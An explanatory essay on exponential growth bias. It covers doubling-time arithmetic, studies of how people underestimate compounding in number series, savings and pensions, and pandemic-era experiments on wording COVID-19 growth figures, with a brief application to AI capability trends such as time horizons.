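# Exponential growth bias and how to communicate trends as well as current levels

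## What is the difference between a level and a trend?

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a compounding quantity becomes. A quantity compounds when each increase is a percentage of the total so far. Money compounds in a savings account with no withdrawals, and infections compound early in an epidemic, when every new case can produce more cases. The bias matters most to people who have to report on such a quantity while it is still small.

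Accurate statements about a level and a trend can leave opposite impressions. A health ministry can report that a country has fewer than a thousand infections and that the number doubles every three days. Readers tend to remember only the first statement, perhaps because they can picture a single number, whereas understanding the second takes arithmetic. Writers on AI policy now face the same problem, because the main laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology found little effect, while the measured capabilities of AI systems are rising steeply.

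### Growth rates and doubling times

A level is how large a quantity is on a given date. A trend is how the quantity changes over time, and identifying one requires measurements from several dates. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities to consider a country with 974 infections. Without protective measures, infections would grow by 26% a day and reach about one million after thirty days. With the measures, they would grow by 9% a day and reach about 13,000. The starting level is the same in both cases, so a reader who knows only that level cannot tell which outcome to expect.

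The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity grows in each period, here 26% or 9% a day. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Anyone who has one of these figures can work out the other. If a quantity starts at Q and grows by a fraction r in each period, then after t periods it stands at Q × (1 + r)^t. To find the doubling time, set that expression equal to 2Q. The Q on each side cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

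doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the answer comes out in the same unit of time as the growth rate. For growth of 26% a day, r is 0.26, and the formula gives 0.693 / 0.231, or 3.0 days. For 9% a day it gives 0.693 / 0.086, or 8.0 days. Many people use a shortcut and divide 72 by the percentage. That works well for 9% (8 days) and less well for 26% (2.8 days), and the error widens as growth gets faster.

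Because Q cancels, the doubling time does not depend on the starting level. At the same growth rate, a country with fewer infections will therefore reach any given higher level later, but it will still reach it. A country with 97 infections has about a tenth as many as a country with 974, so it looks far safer when only the levels are compared. If infections in both countries double every three days, the first country is about ten days behind the second.

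"Exponential" describes the form of growth, not its speed. A sum that earns 1% a year grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. Calling growth exponential also does not mean that the rate will last. A doubling time summarises how fast a quantity is growing now, so a forecast based on it assumes that the rate will hold.

### Adding and doubling

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period, and exponential growth adds a constant percentage. A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 in the first period will reach 7 after six periods if it keeps adding 1, and 64 if it keeps doubling.

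| Period | Adds 1 each time | Doubles each time | First series, height on a logarithmic axis | Second series, height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 2.8 | 6 |

If two quantities start at 1, and one grows by 1 each period while the other doubles, both will be 2 at the second measurement. Two dated figures therefore cannot show which kind of growth is under way. The third measurement is 3 or 4, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By the time the difference is obvious, the doubling quantity is already several times larger than linear growth would have made it.

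The last two columns of the table give each series' height on a logarithmic axis, counted in doublings above the starting value. On such an axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 32 to 64. The doubling series rises one step every period and makes a straight line whose steepness shows the growth rate. If the growth rate falls, the line bends downward, which a reader can spot at once. The series that adds 1 each period makes a curve that flattens, because going from 6 to 7 is a much smaller proportional gain than going from 1 to 2. On an ordinary axis, constant addition makes the straight line, and doubling makes a curve that stays low for a while and then rises steeply. The drawback of a logarithmic axis is that a reader who does not look at the labels may take a large difference for a modest one, since the gap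 between 7 and 64 is only a little over three steps.

Infections in the Swiss scenario grow in the same way as the numbers in the doubling column. At 26% growth a day, the country adds about 250 infections on the first day and about 206,000 on the thirtieth. Halfway through the month, the total is about 31,000, or 3% of the final million. Half of that million is added in the last three days.

Someone who took the first day's increase and added it thirty times would expect about 8,600 infections at the end of the month. This is linearisation, which means treating growth by a constant percentage as if it were growth by a constant amount. Some researchers define exponential growth bias as linearisation. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022), which traces work on the subject back to the 1970s, uses the economists Stango and Zinman's definition, "the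 pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Schonger and Sele count anyone who underestimates the growth as biased, whatever their reasoning. Their broader definition is safer for general use, because people can guess too low without having a straight line in mind. Guesses can be close to linear, though. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), participants guessed five days of coronavirus case counts, and their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

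### Uplift and time horizons

In AI research, uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Researchers usually estimate it by giving the same task to two comparable groups and letting only one use the AI. The result is a level, and it applies to the AI models, participants and tasks in that study. Some companies also use "uplift" for the help AI gives their own staff, as OpenAI does in *Research acceleration* (2026).

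A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then estimates the task length at which a system would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long it can work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

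The doubling-time formula also works in reverse, converting a doubling time into a growth rate. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated that the time horizon of the most capable systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is growth of about 10% a month, or a little more than a tripling every year. "10% a month" probably sounds the least dramatic, although all three figures describe the same trend.

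OpenAI has published an internal estimate that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The level is 46% as of October, and the trend is a doubling in seven months, based on only two dates. The doubling time is of little use for projecting this series further because a share, unlike a time horizon, cannot exceed 100%, so 46% can double only once more, to 92%.

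### Epidemics, climate and AI

The trend matters in epidemics, climate change and AI because responses to all three take time. Suppose the government in the Swiss scenario needs twelve days to bring in a protective measure. If infections double every three days, the 974 cases will grow to about 15,600 by the time the measure starts. If they double every eight days, there will be about 2,800. The government has to plan for the level on the day the measure takes effect, and it cannot estimate that level without the trend. In climate policy the delay is longer, since power stations and buildings stay in use for decades. In AI policy, an uplift study takes months to run and publish, and developers release new models in the meantime.

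The three do not grow by the same law, though, and a method of explanation that suits one may mislead in another.

Epidemics come closest to textbook exponential growth. Berg and colleagues cite studies that found exponential spread early in the COVID-19 pandemic and near-exponential growth of Ebola in districts of Liberia and Sierra Leone, and they note that the pattern is especially typical of the initial stages of an outbreak. If infections kept doubling every three days, a country with a million would have about ten million after ten days, which is more than the population of Switzerland. The growth rate therefore has to fall, either because people change their behaviour or because the disease runs out of people to infect.

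Carbon dioxide behaves differently because it stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so its concentration on any date reflects decades of past emissions. If the world held its emissions constant, the concentration would keep rising by a roughly similar amount each year, in a nearly straight line. A modest cut in emissions would slow the rise without reversing it. The typical mistake is to hear that emissions have stopped growing and conclude that the concentration has too. Giving people a doubling time would not correct this misunderstanding of accumulation.

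With AI, the shape of the growth curve depends partly on the unit of measurement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Sinha et al., 2026) proposes a simple mechanism for this. If a task consists of n separate steps and a system gets each step wrong with probability e, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − e)^n. The longest task it completes half the time is the n for which this probability equals one half. For small error rates, that is roughly 0.69 / e, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the task. A system that errs on 2% of steps can manage tasks of about 34 steps, one that errs on 1% can manage about 69, and one that errs on 0.5% about 138.

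As the score per step rises from 98% to 99% to 99.5%, it flattens near its ceiling, while the length of task the same systems can complete doubles twice. This is how one commentator can describe AI progress as levelling off while another describes it as exponential, without either being mistaken. The explanation is idealised, because real tasks are messier than a chain of independent steps. Task length also keeps growing exponentially only while developers keep exponentially increasing the computing power used in training, because error rates typically fall as a power of that computing power.

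Equal steps on a logarithmic axis of task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human working time. Between about two and thirty minutes, tasks that take people longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph.

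## How far do people underestimate compounding growth, and why?

The size of the error depends on the task. When people must work out the growth rate from a series of numbers, a typical guess can be fifty times too low. When they know the growth rate and the number of periods, as in a question about savings, most still guess too low, but for a single deposit at ordinary interest rates the typical shortfall is less than half the correct amount. Psychologists began studying number series in the 1970s. Economists later studied savings and debt, and the two groups developed different models of the error.

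### Extending a series of numbers

Most later work cites a 1975 experiment in which Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of an index, such as a measure of pollution, and asked them to estimate its value five years after the last one. One series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the previous one, so at the same rate the index would reach about 22,000. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022), a critical re-examination of the experiment, reports that about nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that.

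Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the guesses in a model with two parameters. If a quantity starts at a and multiplies by c in every period, its true value after t periods is a × c^t. In their model a person perceives it as

α × a × c^(βt)

where β is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account, and α is a general readiness to give large numbers. Someone for whom both equal 1 makes no error. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), put β for most of the 1975 participants at about 0.20 when they read the series as numbers and 0.04 when they saw it as a graph. With a β of 0.20, five years of growth count as one. If α is 1, a person who has just read the figure 148 will expect about 400 five years later, not 22,000. The value of α varied a good deal between participants, so their guesses did too.

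Population growth can also be shown as a fall in the land available per person, so Timmers and Wagenaar then gave 35 students in Utrecht series that shrank, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403. One group estimated the value five years on, which for this series is 3. The median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students answered about correctly. The other group estimated when the series would reach a stated level and did even better, with at least three-quarters of the students within two years of the correct answer. Timmers and Wagenaar acknowledged that a shrinking series has an advantage, because the answer must lie between the last figure and zero. Shrinking series also improved estimates made from graphs, but by less.

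Showing people more data points does not seem to improve their estimates of exponential growth, and may make them worse. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this on 128 psychology students in Leiden in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). The students saw series that covered the same range, but some saw three figures (for example 3, 20, 148), some saw five, and some saw seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They then estimated how high the series would go over a further stretch of the same length, "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". For this series the right answer is about 8,100. The lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the replies imply a typical guess of about 780 from three figures, 440 from five and 320 from seven.

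Seeing more figures made the students' guesses worse. Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring figures, which shrink when figures are given more often. β was near zero in all the groups, so the students who saw only three figures had no better sense of the growth rate. They seem only to have felt that the answer should be large. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a health agency that switches from weekly to daily totals may make growth look slower to its readers.

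The psychologist Gregory Jones had predicted the opposite. He proposed that people extend the simplest smooth curve (a polynomial) that passes through the figures. In the series 3, 20, 148, the steps are 17 and 128, an increase of 111. If the step keeps growing by 111, the next two steps are 239 and 350, and the series reaches 737, close to what the students who saw three figures guessed. With seven figures, the same method gives about 4,000, more than ten times the students' typical answer.

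In a set of experiments published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimate growth even when they watch it happen instead of seeing it in numbers or graphs. Here too, people did worse when they saw the process at more points in time. The experiments were named after an old puzzle about duckweed that doubles every day and covers a pond on the thirtieth day. When asked on which day it covered half the pond, many people say the fifteenth, but the answer is the twenty-ninth.

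### How much rests on the 1975 study

Hamann calls the 1975 experiment seriously flawed and notes that researchers cite it more and more often. He also treats it as a reminder that even experienced researchers easily underestimate exponential dynamics. If he is right, the problem extends to Timmers and Wagenaar's follow-ups, which used much the same task and interpreted the answers with the same model.

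Participants had to infer the growth rate from rounded numbers, and a small difference in the inferred rate becomes a large one in the forecast after five periods. Someone who uses the rise from 3 to 7 will multiply by 2.33 each year and end at about 10,000, while someone who uses the rise from 7 to 20 will multiply by 2.86 and end at about 28,000. A guess below half of the official answer can therefore come from sound reasoning, so the share of participants below that line is a poor measure of bias. A guess of 400 can't be explained this way, because no pair of neighbouring figures in the series supports it.

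The estimates of β are the least secure part of this work. They come from steep series, from students who had twenty or thirty seconds for each problem, and from a single research group. The evidence that the bias exists does not depend on them. Economists have found it in savings questions that state the growth rate, so people don't have to infer it from rounded figures. Later work using different methods found it too, including *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) and pandemic studies that asked people to guess coronavirus case counts.

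### Savings and debt

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman introduced exponential growth bias to economics in 2009. They used the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked American households a question about the interest rate on a loan. According to Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), households that made larger errors on the question had more short-term debt relative to their income, held less of their wealth in shares, saved less and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different. In a later paper, Stango and Zinman found that the gap between the interest rates the most and least biased borrowers paid shrank when American law began to require lenders to disclose the annual percentage rate and the authorities enforced the rule. This suggests that lenders had been charging the most biased customers more.

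All of this depends on one survey question, which respondents had no financial reason to answer carefully. Levy and Tasoff point out that a wrong answer might also reflect a mistaken idea of what loans normally cost. To measure the bias directly, they gave a representative sample of Americans ten online questions about how much one investment must be worth to match another. In a typical question, participants had to work out what fixed sum would equal the final value of an asset that grows at a stated rate for a stated number of periods. Levy and Tasoff paid them for accuracy and let them use any help, including calculators and friends.

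Levy and Tasoff also needed a new model because the older one fits such questions badly. In the older model, people underestimate growth even over a single period, before any interest has compounded, but three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's sample got the one-period question exactly right. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, people would perceive 10% growth over one period as about 2%. They would also expect money invested at 10% to multiply by only 1.46 after twenty periods, when simple interest alone would triple it.

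Levy and Tasoff's model supposes that people picture interest as going into two accounts. A fraction α of the interest goes back into the investment and earns further interest. The remaining fraction, 1 − α, goes under a mattress and earns nothing. If the growth rate is r and the number of periods is n, the person expects the money to multiply by

(1 + αr)^n + (1 − α)rn

This α measures accuracy and is unrelated to the α in the older model. When α is 1, the second term disappears and the formula gives the correct answer, (1 + r)^n. When α is 0, it gives 1 + rn, which is simple interest, or full linearisation. When n is 1, the formula gives 1 + r for any α, so nobody makes an error over a single period.

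The third column of the table below applies the formula to the Swiss scenario, in which infections grow by 26% a day for thirty days.

| Accuracy α | Expected multiple, 10% a period for 20 periods | Expected multiple, 26% a period for 30 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full linearisation) | 3.0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 43 |
| 0.6 (median American) | 4.0 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 291 |
| 1 (correct) | 6.7 | 1,026 |

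In the savings example, a person with an α of 0.5 gets less than a fifth of the way from simple interest to the right answer. Simple interest gives a multiple of 3.0, and the true multiple is 1.1^20, or 6.7. The formula gives this person 1.05^20, which is 2.65, plus half of 2, for a total of 3.65. The estimate is low because most of the growth in the final periods comes from interest on interest that this person has left out.

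The same α causes a much larger error when growth is fast. The median American in the study would expect about 60% of the correct savings total, but only about 8% of the correct number of infections. The second figure assumes that people make the same mistake about infections as about money, which the savings study did not test. The figure fits *Intuition and exponential growth*, a later paper by Schonger and Sele, in which the bias was more common at faster growth rates.

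About a third of the sample had an α of 0, meaning they treated compound interest as simple interest. The median was 0.6, and 96% of people were below 1. That 96% includes people who fell only slightly short, and Levy and Tasoff report considerable measurement error in individual values of α, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone has a large bias. The median is also somewhat uncertain, since Levy and Tasoff's 2012 draft put it at 0.53. The share who ignore compounding altogether is better supported, because Goda and colleagues also found it to be about a third in another representative American sample.

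Levy and Tasoff found that people who perceived compounding accurately (α = 1) had 55–90% more accumulated assets than people who treated growth as linear (α = 0), after allowing for income, education, age and other differences. Part of this correlation could run the other way, if managing more money teaches people about compounding. In what they describe as a rough calculation, Levy and Tasoff estimated that the bias costs the median American the equivalent of 2–5% of lifetime wealth.

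In this model, people neglect compounding between periods, so their error depends on the period over which the growth rate is stated. Growth of 10% a year for twenty years is the same as growth of about 0.8% a month or 159% a decade. Someone who ignores compounding entirely would expect money to multiply by 2.9 if given the monthly rate, 3.0 if given the yearly rate and 4.2 if given the rate per decade. The true multiple is 6.7. Stating growth over longer periods should therefore reduce the error. The pandemic experiments with doubling times later tested this prediction.

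### Regular saving

Most people who save for retirement pay in a little at a time, which makes the total harder to work out than for a single deposit. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), an unrefereed working paper from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, compared the two situations. Its first participants were 77 members of the public who had volunteered for a television programme on personal finance. They estimated what €1,000 would become at 5% a year, and then what they would have if they put in €1,000 every year at the same rate.

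For the single deposit, the median answer after five years was 98% of the correct amount. Adding €50 a year also gives 98%, so people could have ignored compounding and still looked accurate. After twenty years the median answer was 84% of the correct €2,653. Adding €50 a year gives €2,000, or 75%, which was the lower quartile, so the median person had allowed for some compounding, but too little. The paper instead equates the median answer with linearisation.

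Regular saving produced much larger errors. The median answer was 60% of the correct total after twenty years. After forty years it was 34%, or about €43,000 when the right answer was nearly €127,000. Adding up the forty payments with simple interest on each would have given €81,000. The median answer was close to the €40,000 paid in, as though the money had hardly grown, and the lower quartile was about €24,000, less than the payments themselves. Levy and Tasoff found the same thing in their own questions about regular contributions, where a third of the answers were below the total paid in. Neglect of compounding cannot explain answers that low, so these people had trouble with the addition as well.

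American students did no better over long periods. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011), a majority of the mostly undergraduate participants expected savings to grow linearly over forty years.

### Experience, education and money

Practice with compounding seems to help much more than general education does. McGowan and colleagues put similar questions to 39 people at a conference on economics and psychology, nearly all of them academic researchers, who had thirty seconds and no calculator. For a deposit of €1,000 at 5% over thirty years, the median answer was €4,500, close to the correct €4,322. But a quarter of them guessed less than 58% of the correct amount, and another quarter guessed nearly four times the correct amount or more. They knew that the answer should be higher than linear growth would give, but not how much higher.

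Experts in other settings have done worse. In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers found that trained professionals underestimated compounding growth, as did students they had taught about the bias. Berg and colleagues cite studies that found the bias even in people with advanced education in mathematics. In Levy and Tasoff's national sample, α, their measure of the bias, did not correlate with education or age.

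The bias may depend on whether a person knows the specific calculation. In *Exponential Growth Bias Matters*, Foltice and Langer (2015) found that undergraduates at a leading American university who knew about compound growth and could apply the formula consistently were significantly less biased than those who could not, even in their intuitive estimates. Older students were more likely than first-year students to have heard of compound growth, but their estimates were no better. Instead of the formula, people can divide 72 by the percentage growth rate to approximate the doubling time. McGowan and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and Hoch, who found that experts often relied on this shortcut, and that teaching it to people who had not known it led more of them to answer a question about savings correctly.

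Living with high inflation may also reduce the bias. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Gideon Keren compared people in Canada with people in Israel, where prices had been rising very fast for several years. He gave them an inflation rate and asked what a product would cost in the future. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis' errors were significantly smaller. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that Keren had analysed his data with the wrong model and that a polynomial of the kind Jones had proposed earlier fitted better. This objection concerns the shape of the curve that people have in mind and does not undermine Keren's comparison between the two countries. However, that comparison cannot separate the effect of inflation from other differences between the countries.

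Paying people for accuracy does not remove the bias. In Levy and Tasoff's online study, participants earned more for better answers and could use a calculator, but a third still ignored compounding. Showing some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate had no effect on their answers.

### People do not know that they are guessing badly

The bias would do people little harm if they knew they had it, because they could get help. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) tested whether people know they have it, using 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California. The students answered 32 questions about growing investments without calculators or phones. They could earn up to $25 for one question, picked at random. An answer 10% out lost one dollar, and an answer 50% out earned nothing.

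Before giving their final answers, the students said how much they would pay to receive the correct answer. Those who had no help went on to earn an average of $11.33, while the correct answer guaranteed $25, so it was worth $13.67 on average. The students were willing to pay $5.70. By this measure 86% of them were overconfident, and those with the lowest α tended to be the most overconfident. The instructions should have led them to offer more, since they explained the best strategy and included a test question whose answer, $15.50, the students could have copied.

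Levy and Tasoff also offered students a spreadsheet. The students were willing to pay $4.59 for it on average, but those who received it did no better than those who did not, perhaps because they lacked the skill to set up the problem. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, call this difficulty conceptual and distinguish it from difficulty with the arithmetic, which a calculator can remove. Their participants also greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and the amount they would pay for help with the arithmetic hardly depended on how much the help would have improved their answers.

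These results come mostly from students in laboratories, and people making a real pension decision may take more care. Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who publishes a growth rate and expects readers to use a calculator if they need one, because the readers who most need one are the least likely to think they do.

### Do people draw a straight line?

Linearisation explains part of the evidence very well. A third of American adults gave answers that fit simple interest, and the median Irish answer for a five-year period matched simple interest to the euro. Over a few periods at a low interest rate, a straight line is a good approximation, so people may learn to use it and never find out where it fails.

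Straight-line extrapolation does not explain the guesses for the number series. In the 1978 experiment, one series had seven figures and ended in 39, 76, 148. Repeating the last step of 72 six times gives 580, but the typical guess was about 320. With five figures, the same method gives 520, and the typical guess was about 440. These students expected less growth than a straight line through the last two points would give, although a few may have drawn their line through earlier points, where the steps were smaller. The regular savers in Ireland also guessed well below what simple interest would give.

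A second possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the latest value they have seen and adjust it too little. This fits both the guesses that fell below the straight line and people's success with the shrinking series, where the large early numbers and the limit at zero lead them towards the right range.

Two findings count against anchoring as a general explanation for why people underestimate growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria had some participants extend the series one year at a time, so that each guess started from a new, higher number. If people make one inadequate adjustment to whatever number they start from, five steps should have produced five adjustments and a higher final answer. But these participants used the same growth factor as those who made one large jump. And in Levy and Tasoff's questions, most people made no error over one period, where anchoring on the starting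 value should already have lowered their answers.

### Expecting growth to weaken

Forecasting researchers have found a wider pattern called trend damping, in which people tend to expect a trend to continue more weakly than past data suggest. Their forecasts are therefore too low for a rising series and too high for a falling one. In 2013 Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued that this habit may be an adaptation to people's environment. Growth that looks exponential is often the early part of a curve that levels off, as in an epidemic or a population that outgrows its food. Someone who has seen many such cases is right to expect the next one to slow down, and the problems psychologists set may involve an unusual kind of growth.

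Some quantities that experts treat as exponential may not be. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity across countries and periods has grown by roughly constant amounts, rather than by the constant percentage a year that economists usually assume. Forecasts based on constant amounts were also more useful over the medium term. If so, a person who extrapolated productivity in a straight line would have forecast it better than the standard theory.

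Falling series can show whether people damp a trend or linearise it, because the two lead to opposite errors. If something worth 100 loses 10% of its remaining value each year, it is worth about 59 after five years. Someone who linearises will subtract 10 each year and get 50, while someone who damps the trend will expect the losses to shrink faster than they do and estimate more than 59.

People underestimate a declining quantity in some tasks and overestimate it in others. When Levy and Tasoff stated the rate of decline, people's answers were too low, as linearisation predicts. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students a falling series without stating the rate. Their fitted values imply that the median student's forecast was too high for all but the slowest declines. For a series that fell by 45% a year, the correct value after five years was 5% of the last figure, and the median student expected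 about 9%. A straight-line forecast would have fallen below zero.

People probably make different mistakes depending on what they know. When they know the growth rate and the number of periods, they only have to calculate, and the mistake is to leave out some or all of the compounding. They don't have to judge whether growth will slow, so trend damping cannot explain why a third of Americans answer such questions with simple interest. When people see only past figures, they have to judge both how fast the quantity is growing and how long the growth will last, and damping can affect both judgments.

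Whether people damp a trend depends on its shape, though. Ciccione and colleagues had 521 people extend scatterplots, and their forecasts were accurate and nearly unbiased for linear trends but too low for exponential ones. Anyone who defends damping as an adaptation has to explain why people would expect steep curves to weaken but straight lines to continue. That expectation is reasonable if steep growth is the kind that usually runs into limits, but the experiment did not test whether participants had this reason in mind.

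Even when people are told to assume steady growth, their low guesses may reflect an expectation that growth will slow. The Leiden students read that the process would continue uninhibited and still guessed a tenth of the right answer or less, but they may have ignored that condition because they found it implausible.

Such guesses would be reasonable only if growth were about to collapse, and nothing in the five figures that participants saw suggested a collapse. In the 1975 series the index was growing by about 172% a year. For it to reach only 400 after five more years, growth would have to drop at once to 22% a year and stay there. Even if growth halved every year, to 86%, then 43% and so on, the index would end at about 560.

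## Which wordings helped people grasp COVID-19's growth?

Within weeks of the first COVID-19 lockdowns, several groups of psychologists and economists tested changes that a health ministry could make at almost no cost. People's estimates came much closer to the correct answer when they were told how long infections take to double instead of the daily percentage increase, and when they were asked how much time a measure would gain instead of how many infections it would prevent. There is weaker evidence that better estimates increase support for restrictions, and very little evidence about how they affect behavior.

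### A warning and a set of steps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three studies of Americans, all from the second half of March 2020. Lammers, Crusius and Gast recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short paid tasks. In the first study, participants' guesses of case counts over five days rose in almost a straight line and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

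This task tested people's memory of the news as well as their sense of growth. Someone who remembered one figure from that week and guessed nearby figures for the other days would also have underestimated the growth.

Conservatives' estimates rose more slowly than liberals'. Their figures for the first three days were higher than liberals', so they did not simply think the virus was rare. Lammers and colleagues link the difference to President Trump, who had played down the outbreak while the counts were low, but they did not test whether participants got their view from him.

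In the second study, one randomly chosen group read a three-sentence warning before guessing, which explained that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day, that many wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that American cases were actually doubling every three days. People who read the warning still guessed too low, but their guesses curved upward more. They also supported social distancing more than people who had not read it (p = 0.019, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in fifty). Because the warning included the doubling time, the study cannot show whether that number or the rest of the warning helped.

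The third study comes closer to separating the two. All participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then guessed the number of cases fifteen days later. One group also wrote down a guess for every third day along the way, while the other guessed only the final number. The first group's final guesses were 2.73 times as high, and this group was again more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024).

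Estimating in steps had not helped the participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 experiment, probably because they had to work out the growth rate for themselves and so repeated the same mistake five times. The Americans knew the doubling time, and each step lasted exactly that long, so they only had to double a number five times.

### The German replication

In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the stepwise experiment with German political science students in November 2020. They expected a smaller bias because most of the students had recently studied exponential functions at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. They told the students that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March, and asked for the number on 9 April. If infections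 kept doubling every three days, the number would be 1.6 million.

The 63 students in the control group had to notice the doubling themselves. The 61 in the other group read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and they could write down the intermediate results. Their average estimate was 142% higher than the control group's. The American study shows that steps help people who already know the doubling time, while the German one shows that a rule and steps together help people who have to find it. Jäckle and Ettensperger concede that the help may have worked partly by hinting that the growth was exponential.

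They also found that many American participants had given unrealistically high figures at the first step, and that the spread of answers stayed constant from step to step when it should have widened. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10–15% of the American sample did not read the questions properly or clicked at random. These careless answers push the average up, so 173% is probably too large. The effect itself looks reliable, because the German students showed a similar one without this pattern.

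Both experiments asked about a real epidemic, so the right answer is uncertain. Constant doubling is the natural benchmark, but a participant who expected lockdowns to slow the virus would look biased by that standard but might forecast more accurately. The trend-damping explanation raised the same problem for the older studies.

### Doubling times and daily percentages

Schonger and Sele avoided this difficulty by asking about an invented country and specifying its growth in the question. They ran their experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020, after Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops. The participants were students of subjects outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, most often law, medicine and architecture. They received a flat fee of 10 francs and were asked not to use calculators.

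Schonger and Sele described the same epidemic to every student but randomly assigned each student to one of four frames, or ways of stating the same facts. Two frames gave the growth as daily percentages (26% without protective measures and 9% with them), and the other two gave it as doubling times (3 days without and 8 days with). In each pair, one frame asked for the number of cases after thirty days and the other for the time until the country reached a million cases. All students estimated the spread without measures, the spread with measures, and the benefit of the measures, in random order.

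In the table, a biased answer is one that makes the epidemic look slower than it is or the measures less useful than they are. Such an answer gives too few cases, too long a wait before cases reach a million, or too few days gained from the measures.

| Question | Growth stated as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, no measures | Daily percentage | 999,000 | 15,000 | 90% |
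| | Doubling time | 997,000 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, with measures | Daily percentage | 12,900 | 5,000 | 65% |
| | Doubling time | 13,100 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases avoided by the measures | Daily percentage | 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| | Doubling time | 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days to a million, no measures | Daily percentage | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| | Doubling time | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| Days to a million, with measures | Daily percentage | 80 | 90 | 54% |
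| | Doubling time | 80 | 80 | 28% |
| Days gained by the measures | Daily percentage | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| | Doubling time | 50 | 50 | 36% |

The median student who read that cases grow by 26% a day expected 15,000 cases after a month, about one sixty-fifth of the true number. This estimate is less accurate than research on savings would predict. In Levy and Tasoff's model, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the median American, who was allowed to use a calculator.

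Doubling times raised the median answer to 256,000 cases, seventeen times higher. The savings model predicts some improvement from stating growth over a longer period, but not nearly this much. A person whose accuracy stayed at 0.3 would expect only about 21,000 cases on learning that infections double every three days. The doubling time must also help by giving people a calculation they can do in their heads, since most can double a number several times but hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power. The median answer is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times. Thirty days allow ten doublings, so a typical student may have understood the method and stopped two doublings early, though the data cannot confirm this.

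With measures in place, the median answer from people given doubling times was slightly too high, at 15,000 instead of 13,100. Thirty days contain 3.75 doubling periods of eight days, and rounding up to four would give about 15,600, so rounding could explain the overestimate.

### Cases avoided and time gained

Students had the most trouble judging how many cases a protective measure would prevent, which is what officials want the public to understand. The median estimate among students given daily growth percentages was 8,600, when the true figure was nearly a million. Doubling times helped less here than with other judgments. They raised the median estimate to 82,000, but 87% of students still guessed too low, compared with 94% of those given percentages, and the difference was not statistically significant.

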